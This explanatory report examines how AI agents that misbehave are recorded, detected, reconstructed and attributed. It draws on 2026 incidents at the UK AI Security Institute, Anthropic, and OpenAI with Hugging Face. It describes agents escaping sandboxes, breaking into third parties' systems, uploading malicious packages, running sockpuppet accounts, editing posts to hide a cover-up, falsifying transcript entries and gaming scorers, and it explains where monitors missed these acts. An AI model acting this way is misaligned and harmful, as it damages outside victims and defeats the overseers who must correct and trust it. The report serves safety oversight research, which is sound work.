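# How detectable misbehaving AI agents will remain as their competence increases

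## What it means to detect a misbehaving AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an interface to other software. It misbehaves when it acts outside what its operators asked for or allowed, whether deliberately or by mistake, such as by misreading an instruction. Detection means that someone responsible for the agent, or for a system it accessed, recognises the misbehaviour. In July 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The agents had left clear evidence, but nobody read some of it for months.

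### Agents and the records of their work

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model together with scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools. Beyond that, usage of the term varies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, sets a threshold for inclusion instead of a definition. A product had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, cope with vague instructions and have write access to a computer. Write access matters most for detection because an agent that can change things leaves traces, which are lasting changes in a system or record from which someone can later infer what it did.

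*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a single agent run into inputs, execution and outputs. The agent starts with task instructions, constraints and a set of tools, then works in a loop. At each step, the model produces some text, often including written reasoning, and usually calls a tool, whose result or error message feeds into the next step. The loop may last a handful of calls or several thousand, sometimes with sub-agents working in parallel, and it stops when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on time, steps or cost.

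The transcript of an agent's run records its tool calls, their outputs and usually its reasoning. It is the closest record of what the agent did, and the finished work is a poor substitute. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a coding agent that fixes a bug by understanding it and one that copies the fix from the project's history would both pass. Even a full transcript can have gaps at the start, because the agent's instructions come from the task, the scaffolding and the model's provider. Establishing exactly what the agent saw can therefore take some work.

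A log is a time-ordered record of events that a system writes as they happen. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) treats each entry as a description of one observable occurrence, and says the logs that matter for security come from operating systems, applications and security software. AI researchers use the word more loosely. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a log as any record that arises from using an AI system, including prompts and reasoning. The narrower sense is worth keeping because a transcript and a machine log can record the same moment differently. If an agent runs a script, the transcript may hold only a line with the script's name, while the machine's log lists every file the script opened.

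Telemetry is the measurements and event records that machines and networks send to a monitoring system. Network telemetry typically shows which machine connected to which address, when, and how much data passed between them. Its coverage is incomplete. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the Google-owned security firm's investigations of break-ins during 2025, describes intruders who established themselves in devices at the edge of the network, where standard telemetry is typically missing.

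The last source of evidence is the victim's own logs. When an agent reaches a stranger's website or database, the owner's systems may record the visit, but they show only what arrived, and often not that an AI agent sent it. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, seven publish stable identifiers and address ranges that a website can check a visitor against. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically. What users can see also varies. Ten products provide detailed traces of the agent's actions with visible reasoning, while twelve offer no usage monitoring or only a notice that the user has reached a limit.

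If the agent is under suspicion, an investigator can rely on some of these records more than others. A record is independent if the agent cannot write to or change the system that holds it. A victim's logs are independent until the agent gains control of the machine that stores them. A transcript is independent if the scaffolding saves it somewhere the agent's tools cannot reach. Mandiant advises organisations to forward logs to a central store immediately, so that the evidence survives even if an intruder takes over the original machine. Tamper-evident logs also help protect the evidence, because they make any alteration discoverable.

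Even if the scaffolding stores a model's written reasoning exactly, that reasoning may not be a full or accurate account of why the model acted. In September 2026, Anthropic conceded that its first report on its models' break-ins had made overly strong claims about what a model believed, based on what the model had written.

### Five questions inside one word

To call misbehaviour "detectable" is to run together at least five questions:

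1. Did any system record the action?
2. Did an alert fire? Alerts come from a monitor, meaning a person, program or AI model that reads logs, transcripts or telemetry for signs of misbehaviour.
3. Did someone responsible understand the alert? Only at this point has detection occurred.
4. Can investigators reconstruct the events, that is, work out what the agent did, in what order and with what effect?
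5. Can they attribute the events, that is, establish who or what was behind them?

Security practice already treats recording events, recognizing an incident and identifying who caused it as separate jobs. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) has separate entries for generating log records, alerting staff and declaring an incident once events meet set criteria. Staff work out the sequence of events later, when they also try to identify the "threat actors" involved.

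The same misbehavior can count as detected under one definition and undetected under another. Suppose a company uses an agent to match supplier invoices to payments. One night the agent cannot find a bank reference, finds a saved password in a shared folder, and uses it to open the payroll system, where it reads several salary records. The payroll system logs the login and every record the agent reads. The late hour triggers an alert, but in the morning a technician assumes that a clerk was finishing the month-end accounts and closes the alert.

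Ten weeks later, an employee finds her salary in an invoice spreadsheet, and the company investigates. It deletes detailed logs after sixty days, so only the alert remains, which gives a time and the name of an account shared by four employees. The action left a record and set off an alert, but nobody detected it for seventy days. By then, the payroll system no longer held enough evidence to reconstruct the action or attribute it. If the agent's supplier still has the transcript, that file might be enough to do both.

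Real cases vary in the same way. Mandiant reports that intrusions using stealthy malware called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, while standard log retention was 90 days. Victims therefore detected the intrusions but could not fully reconstruct them, including how the intruder first got in. At the other end of the range, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the July break-in at that company, which hosts AI models and datasets, from about 17,600 logged actions.

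The seventy days in the office example are its dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its detection. Security firms usually report a median across many cases, which Reed (2023) defines as the median number of days an attacker is present before detection. Mandiant put the worldwide figure at 14 days for 2025. Many AI agents are allowed into the system, so their dwell time has to be counted from the first unauthorised act. An agent may also finish long before anyone notices. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the company found them weeks or months afterwards. In such cases, the measure of oversight is the time until detection, which is much longer than the time the agent was present.

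A monitor can raise a false alarm by flagging acceptable conduct, or miss a case by failing to flag real misbehaviour. Making a monitor more sensitive usually reduces missed cases but increases false alarms, and NIST asks organisations only to bring both down to acceptable levels. For rare and serious acts, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues argue that missed cases deserve more attention. Their reason is that a person can check the few flagged runs by hand, which holds as long as the monitor does flag only a few.

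Detection can miss cases for mundane reasons. To find runs in which a model had refused to continue, Dubois and colleagues searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search caught some refusals but missed others that used different words.

### Evidence that exists and evidence that someone finds

Misbehaviour is detectable in principle if the evidence exists and a competent reader with access to it would recognise what it shows. It is detectable in practice if someone finds that evidence in time to act on it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. The agents took no effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence in any of these cases, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them "if applied". This conclusion is about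 detectability in principle, since it leaves open whether such monitoring is applied in practice.

A misbehaving agent can go undetected for months even when its developer has the transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the earliest of the three dated from April. Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to search its transcripts on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the following day. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, because the first search had left out a set of transcripts that nobody had opened.

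How soon misbehavior must be detected depends on the purpose of detecting it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), separates auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A monitor that reads the transcript during a run can stop the run. Someone who reads it three months later can still warn the victims and correct the fault, but any stolen data is already gone. However, NIST notes that the signs of an attack may be more obvious in its later stages, when the damage may also be much larger.

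### Competence, and the rate of misbehaviour

"More competent" can mean three different things. An agent can be more skilled at its task, such as writing code, finding files or, in a security test, breaking into a machine. It can be more skilled at concealment, which means keeping evidence from arising or making it misleading or hard to find. It can also know more about how it is watched, including what its environment records, who reads the records, and whether its current task is a test.

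An agent can be an excellent programmer without knowing what the network around it logs, and it can know exactly how it is monitored without being able to change the monitoring. METR (2026) partly reflects these distinctions by scoring incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond its bounds and one for the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Of the 44 incidents, 25 had elements of both, and in five the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The scales grade what the agent did, so a low score on the second is weak evidence that the agent could not have hidden its tracks, since it may not have tried. On awareness of monitoring, UK AISI reports that leading models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

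An agent's skill at its task may affect how visible its misbehavior is, even when it hides nothing. An agent that makes fewer mistakes produces fewer error messages for a monitor to notice, while one that can work for longer produces longer logs. It isn't obvious in advance which effect is larger.

The number of known incidents depends on both how often agents misbehave and how often someone detects it. If *r* is the base rate, the share of runs in which the agent misbehaves, and *d* is the share of those cases that someone detects, then *N* runs produce *N* × *r* × *d* known incidents. With a million runs, a base rate of one in 10,000 and half of all cases detected, there are 100 incidents, of which 50 are known. If the known count falls to 25 over another million runs a year later, the base rate may have halved, or the share of cases detected may have halved.

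METR's catalogue includes only incidents that somebody caught and reported, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe ones that companies failed to notice or report. The finding that routine monitoring would have sufficed therefore applies only to misbehaviour that had already come to light. Whether it will still hold as agents improve is an open question. That depends on whether their misbehaviour still leaves evidence in places they cannot alter, and whether someone recognises that evidence soon enough to act on it.

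## What misbehaving agents have left behind

METR's catalogue is the broadest collection of cases of agents caught misbehaving. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since published much fuller accounts of a few incidents, including what evidence the agents left and how long it took anyone to look at it.

### METR's catalogue

METR started the catalogue for a risk report covering February and March 2026. By June it held 44 incidents, none of them from that summer's disclosures. Eighteen come from METR's own capability evaluations and are mostly cases of agents cheating on a task. Another 24 come from public documents, which METR searched with an AI agent. Of these, 21 appear in Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes about its models, and three in an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of the 24 happened in real use. AI companies shared the last two anonymously.

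METR's *Progress Report* (2026) rates incidents on two scales, overreach and deception. Breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running software) counts as overreach, and lying to the user or erasing records counts as deception. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier the agent stays within the bounds of its task, and in the highest it resists a human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each incident within its tier. For deception, it judges how hard the conduct would have been to discover reliably. Claude Opus 4.7 was also the agent in at least seven of the incidents.

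Five of the agents could have fooled their users even on a closer look, but none effectively erased evidence. An agent can mislead its user without changing the transcript. For example, if it copies an answer and claims to have solved the problem honestly, the transcript still shows the copying.

The 44 incidents are a poor sample of what agents do. In its own evaluations, METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and picked the ones it found most interesting after a quick review, so the incidents in the catalogue are probably more dramatic than typical ones. Nearly half the entries come from Anthropic's system cards, which may reflect how much the company publishes as well as how its models behave. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it warns that many public accounts contain too little detail to grade easily.

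The catalogue includes only incidents that somebody caught, so it would omit any agent that had erased every sign of its misbehaviour. The finding that no agent effectively erased evidence counts more strongly against partial erasure, because an agent that wiped one record could still have been caught through another, and METR lists no case where an agent did this effectively.

METR has other reasons to think that agents were bad at hiding in early 2026. Its *Progress Report* describes agents that could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, but did significantly worse on challenges that required stealth or anticipating an adversary. METR also concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a minimal "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not hide one of significant size from an active investigation.

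Misbehaving agents are detectable more because they plan in writing than because the monitors are strong. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thinks this would be very hard for current models, because a model has to plan in writing. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

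### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can hack by giving them simulated networks to break into. In late July 2026 it was comparing an established network with a new one in 122 runs across seven models. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. Both were common practice in such tests.

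In ten of the runs, agents targeted real people and organisations, taking 19 distinct actions outside the scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

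Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers publish and review software. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people to vouch for its code, and sent messages to real people under false names. In a related episode, an agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

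Much of this took place on a public website, where anyone could read the proposed code and the comments about it, but none of it triggered an alert at the institute. The alert came on the morning of 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get round some of GitHub's network restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and quickly found the malicious code. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

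By then the agents' unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days. The fast containment is good evidence that staff could recognise the misbehaviour once they looked at the agent's records, but weak evidence that they would have looked without the Tor traffic. A connection to GitHub was not unusual, because the institute had allowed internet access. AISI acknowledges that the alert came from general security monitoring after the fact, and that a monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It has since been adding such monitors.

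Unlike the agents in the other cases, this one also tried to cover its tracks. A suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment and warned on GitHub that it was malware. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post that reproduces part of the institute's technical report, describes the agent's response during a run of about 34 hours. The agent denied the accusation and used a second account to claim that the code had been checked and was clean. It then thanked the second account for its "independent verification". According to AISI, the agent also edited its earlier public activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity.

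These efforts changed what people on GitHub could see, but the institute's own records still held the agent's written reasoning, including its plan to make the second account look like an unconnected reviewer. The transcript was much stronger evidence than a public post, which its author can usually edit, because the institute held it. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's systems, so the incident does not show whether one could have altered its transcript too.

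AISI could not say when, if ever, the agent realised that it was dealing with real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The agent may have seen the cover-up as part of a game. That would affect how we judge its motives, but it still produced the denials and edits, and nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone.

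The institute then began searching its older records for similar behaviour it might have missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has so far scanned around 40,000 past transcripts, containing close to four million messages.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's incidents also began in hacking tests, but its agents were not supposed to have internet access. All four happened in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The instructions told the agent that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, and asked it to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. They did not state which systems were off limits. A configuration error had left the internet connection open.

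In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that automatically examine new packages. One firm's system exposed login details, which the agent used to get into the firm's database.

PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour. They caught only a bad package, and the people running the test learned nothing from its removal. The agent carried on and was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. Anthropic later found the upload in its own review and told PyPI's staff how it had come about.

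In another incident, an older model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company in four separate runs. The company's name was almost identical to the fictional target's. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions on the permitted target before it came across the real company. Over roughly the next 150 actions, it downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account. It also noticed some odd accounts in the system, including one whose name suggested a hacking exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them there. If so, earlier break-ins left traces that a later intruder noticed.

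A third model, which Anthropic uses internally for research, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut that machine down. The model scanned about 9,000 other addresses while looking for it. It tried to enter several outside systems and got into one, where it downloaded files. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

The oldest incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to quit failed because of another configuration error. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access, changed settings to make the system easier to get into, and read one person's private information. It stopped when it used up its computing allowance. The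 transcript recorded both the attempts to quit and the break-in, but nobody at Anthropic read it until August.

In some of these runs, the agents' written reasoning would have helped a reader notice the misbehavior. Early in the PyPI run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real repository would be a real-world attack and was not acceptable, before concluding that the internet it was using was probably simulated. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website with real users. But only 1% of the passages in the January agent's reasoning raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated third party, so a reader would have had to notice the actions themselves.

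Anthropic found no attempt by any of the four models to conceal evidence, but the models may have had little reason to try. Their assignment was to break into a computer, and they mostly described the systems they attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also examining its own models, and its review of the January case was only preliminary.

Of the three incidents that Anthropic identified in July, the one that took longest to discover went unnoticed for between 12 and 16 weeks. The January incident went unnoticed for between six and eight months. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring would have helped expose the problem earlier, and that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

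Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The filters that block hacking by users of its released models flagged more than 40% of the steps in every transcript, even when given only the agent's actions. Many of the flagged steps came before the agent reached the internet, when it was still hacking targets it had permission to hack. An alert would therefore have done little to show whether the agent had gone beyond the hacking it was permitted to do. Anthropic leaves these filters off during hacking tests because they flag so much.

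A separate check, used in Anthropic's coding product to stop dangerous actions, would have blocked 66% of the agent's actions in the PyPI incident and 55% in the attack on the similarly named company. It would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because the run looked like an ordinary exercise. Newer monitors designed to stop agents leaving their sandboxes reliably caught the behaviour. However, Anthropic found that a monitor for reviewing transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the PyPI incident, because the monitor concluded from the agent's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

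### The five questions, case by case

The UK and Anthropic accounts are full enough to answer the five questions for each incident.

| Incident | Recorded? | Alert? | Recognised by the operator? | Reconstructed? | Attributed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, July 2026 | Yes, in transcripts, network monitoring and public posts | Yes, for Tor traffic, up to three days after the activity began | Yes, within an hour of the alert | Yes, as 19 actions in 10 runs | Yes, to specific models and runs |
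| Anthropic, PyPI package | Yes, in the transcript and at PyPI | PyPI's systems removed the package; none reported at Anthropic | Yes, on 24 July | Yes, in detail | Yes, from the transcript |
| Anthropic, similarly named company | Yes, in four transcripts | None reported | Yes, on 24 July | Yes, with one run studied in detail | Yes, from the transcripts |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Yes, in the transcript | None reported | Yes, on 24 July | Yes, in detail | Yes, from the transcript |
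| Anthropic, January 2026 | Yes, in the transcript | None reported | Yes, in August | Yes, in outline | Yes, from the transcript |

Recording worked much better than alerting. Both organisations had records of what their agents did, but no reason to read them. In the four Anthropic cases, nobody was watching for an agent that had reached the internet, because nobody thought one could. The UK institute knew its agents were online but had not expected them to use the connection against real people.

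Attribution looks easy in the table because the organisation running the agent also did the investigating. The people affected had far less evidence. The GitHub maintainer was dealing with what appeared to be several human programmers, and the two victims that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed an intruder. Without the operators' transcripts, it would have been much harder to connect the break-ins with an AI agent, let alone with a particular model and test.

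Most of the evidence on these five incidents still comes from the organisations involved. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four cases. The investigation was initially to last eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI said it also intended to have METR review the UK incident. Neither report appears to have come out by early December 2026. In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did in the UK test. AISI (2026) also described extensive work since July on its security, sandboxing and monitoring.

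In August, METR (2026) also reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its own evaluations. The same month, it published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined in that case were "spoofed", which may complicate the catalogue's finding about intact evidence.

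## How the intrusion into Hugging Face was noticed and reconstructed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face shut them out after about two and a half days. OpenAI took another week to discover that the agents were its own, although some of its staff had seen its agents misbehave in similar ways since late May. Both companies have published reconstructions of the intrusion, as have researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

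### The break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes without direct internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. Some of the tasks may have been impossible: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They got out of the sandbox through Artifactory, an internal server meant only to supply software packages, which they also used as a message board. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, these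 agents used leaked login details and previously unknown software flaws to get into the company's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process uploaded datasets and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

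### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

OpenAI has records of this behaviour from before anyone noticed it. The earliest file that OpenAI has found an agent writing to Artifactory dates from 20 April. The first message followed on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server. That same day, other agents used leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face through OpenAI's controlled browsing service. OpenAI has found no connection between that episode and the July break-in.

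Most of this came to light only in the later investigation. Around 26 May, however, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say what it concluded. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant.

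The first automated alert came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a systematic search for machines that will accept a connection. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

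It is hard to say whether this counts as detection. The staff knew which agents were responsible and roughly what they were doing, but did not treat it as something they had to stop, possibly because a port sweep has an innocent explanation when it comes from a hacking test. The responders also appear to have missed the most serious part, which was that a day earlier agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory and created two administrator accounts of their own.

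Those accounts were discovered by accident. The agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July, and an alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories, altered settings, and added software that let the agents run commands on the server. They correctly concluded that someone had gained administrator access to it. By then the agents had held that access for nine days.

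OpenAI responded quickly. On 5 July, it took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day it had a rebuilt server running and had reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. These steps addressed the server's vulnerability, but they did not explain why agents in a test had spent more than a week running a server they were supposed to download packages from. The rebuild wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

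The agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined. By that evening they had a new message board. In the three hours after the first message, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages there, not counting files. OpenAI's account of the following ten days, a period that includes the entire Hugging Face break-in, mentions no alert.

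Missing the signs in May also had a consequence that would not arise with a human intruder. The research model that later drove most of the attack was in training while the first board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI found that some agents had learned to improvise communication channels during training, which then reinforced the habit. If staff had caught and stopped this early, the model might have been less inclined to do it again.

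### How Hugging Face found the intruders

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system in which a language model tries to separate real signals from daily noise in security telemetry. The system flagged the compromise by connecting several signals rather than from any single event, and the security team then cut off the agents' access. The last action that Hugging Face recovered dates from 14:14 UTC on 13 July. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* says the agents were inside the company's infrastructure for roughly two and a half days.

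Hugging Face could perhaps have responded sooner. The break-in started on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. That suggests a warning may have sat unread over the weekend, although the disclosure doesn't include the time of the first alert.

Hugging Face's response was not the main reason the attack ended. A large share of the agents on the message board, including the ones coordinating the break-in, had stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because so many stopped at once and none had discussed running out of budget. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents a day and a half later. Some of these did not realise what had happened. One guessed that the service was down because of heavy traffic and decided to wait.

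Reconstructing the intrusion took less time than detecting it. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents worked out the order of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from activity that looked like a decoy. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because an investigator submitting attack commands looks much like an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model it could run on its own machines.

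Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face. Before the break-in, the agents had taken over a sandbox that another company's customer had left open to the internet, and they used it as a base. While trying to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine. It matched them with records from its own platform and deciphered most of the material the agents had encrypted, with help from GLM-5.2. The full timeline covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 clusters. It was published on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

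That figure is the number of actions Hugging Face could recover, and the true total may be higher. The sandbox logs were also not an independent record, because the agents had administrator control of the sandbox. Hugging Face could check the logs against those from its own platform, which is a good reason to trust the parts that overlap, but it had less to check them against for what the agents did before they reached its systems. Without the sandbox logs, the company would still have known that someone had broken in, but its account would probably have been much less detailed.

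Even this detailed record was a weak guide to the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation when it announced its role on 21 July. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, reached a somewhat different view. The agents had worked out how to generate correct answers within hours of setting up the board. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI says its scorer made no such check, so the effort gained the agents nothing.

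### Connecting the two investigations

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on or who operated them. It reported the matter to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the incident had affected its data. Neither company yet knew that each held half of the evidence.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged an unusual pattern of requests involving Artifactory's credentials. The agents making these requests were attacking OpenAI's own research network, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. As far as OpenAI has reported, the break-in never set off an alert at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff found it while investigating something else, much as the UK AI Security Institute found its agents' attacks after noticing Tor traffic.

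That day, a different internal model in a separate run also found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used it to regain administrator access. This happened before OpenAI's investigators had connected any of the July activity with Hugging Face.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents gained full control of a machine in a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not describe the agents using these credentials, but it is worrying that they obtained them after the alert.

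OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July. Its responders had found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account, which the agents had used to hold data and tools, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned its models were responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials. Hugging Face had replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. It then told OpenAI that its investigation had also turned up the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account.

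Together, the matching credentials, the server's name and the shared storage account left no serious possibility of coincidence. The credentials alone would have left room for doubt, because the agents collected leaked passwords and keys wherever they could find them and might have picked up some that another intruder had stolen. The server's name was much harder to explain as a coincidence, because it belonged to an internal OpenAI system that would not normally appear in the records of a break-in at another company. The shared storage account tied the two sets of records to the same stolen material.

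Neither company could have settled the question alone. Hugging Face's records may have contained the name of OpenAI's server for days before anyone there understood its significance. OpenAI had the transcripts, but on 19 July it had no reason to search them for Hugging Face. They found the answer because one company, as a routine courtesy, warned the other about exposed credentials and both were willing to share what they had found, whereas an operator with something to hide could have kept quiet.

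Once OpenAI knew where to look, investigators could use its transcripts to attribute the activity much more precisely. Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. They randomly sampled 100 messages and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. About 95% of these agents ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

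Many transcripts were missing some activity, partly because their sandboxes had been reset. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate when they happened. Some transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified. The investigators relied heavily on their own AI agents to analyze the material, and found several errors in those agents' work. Their account of the main events is probably sound, since it draws on both the messages and the transcripts, but their accounts of some minor events rely on summaries that nobody checked in full.

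### Noisy agents and slow decisions

These agents were conspicuous. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Earlier in the month, agents had brought down a server that other research depended on. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions recorded at Hugging Face failed. Failed attempts are useful to defenders because a skilled intruder who already knows the way in has less need to make them.

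Much of the noise came from the number of agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands at once, some with budgets that let them run for days, and hundreds of them were trying variations on the same attack. A single agent with the same skills would have created fewer accounts and would probably not have caused an outage. The outage led OpenAI to the administrator accounts in July, so a smaller group might have kept those accounts for longer.

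The agents took some care, encrypting much of what they moved and directing the attack through ordinary public web services. But in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that wrote about manipulating their transcripts always wanted to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. Because they were worried about the scorer and gave little thought to the security team, their noisiness is weak evidence about how quiet they could have been.

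OpenAI's delay is hard to blame on a lack of evidence. Staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet more than six weeks before the break-in. They had correctly explained the port sweep two weeks before the break-in and found the compromised server six days before it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), a news report on OpenAI's findings, describes this as a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote "should have".

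Part of the trouble seems to have been that it was unclear which team was responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The same focus on security would explain what happened in early July. A security team that finds a hole in a server closes it, but asking why the agents went looking for the hole, and whether they would look for another, was a job for alignment researchers. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of incident. It now plans to define which teams have to respond, and who may halt a run or allow it to restart.

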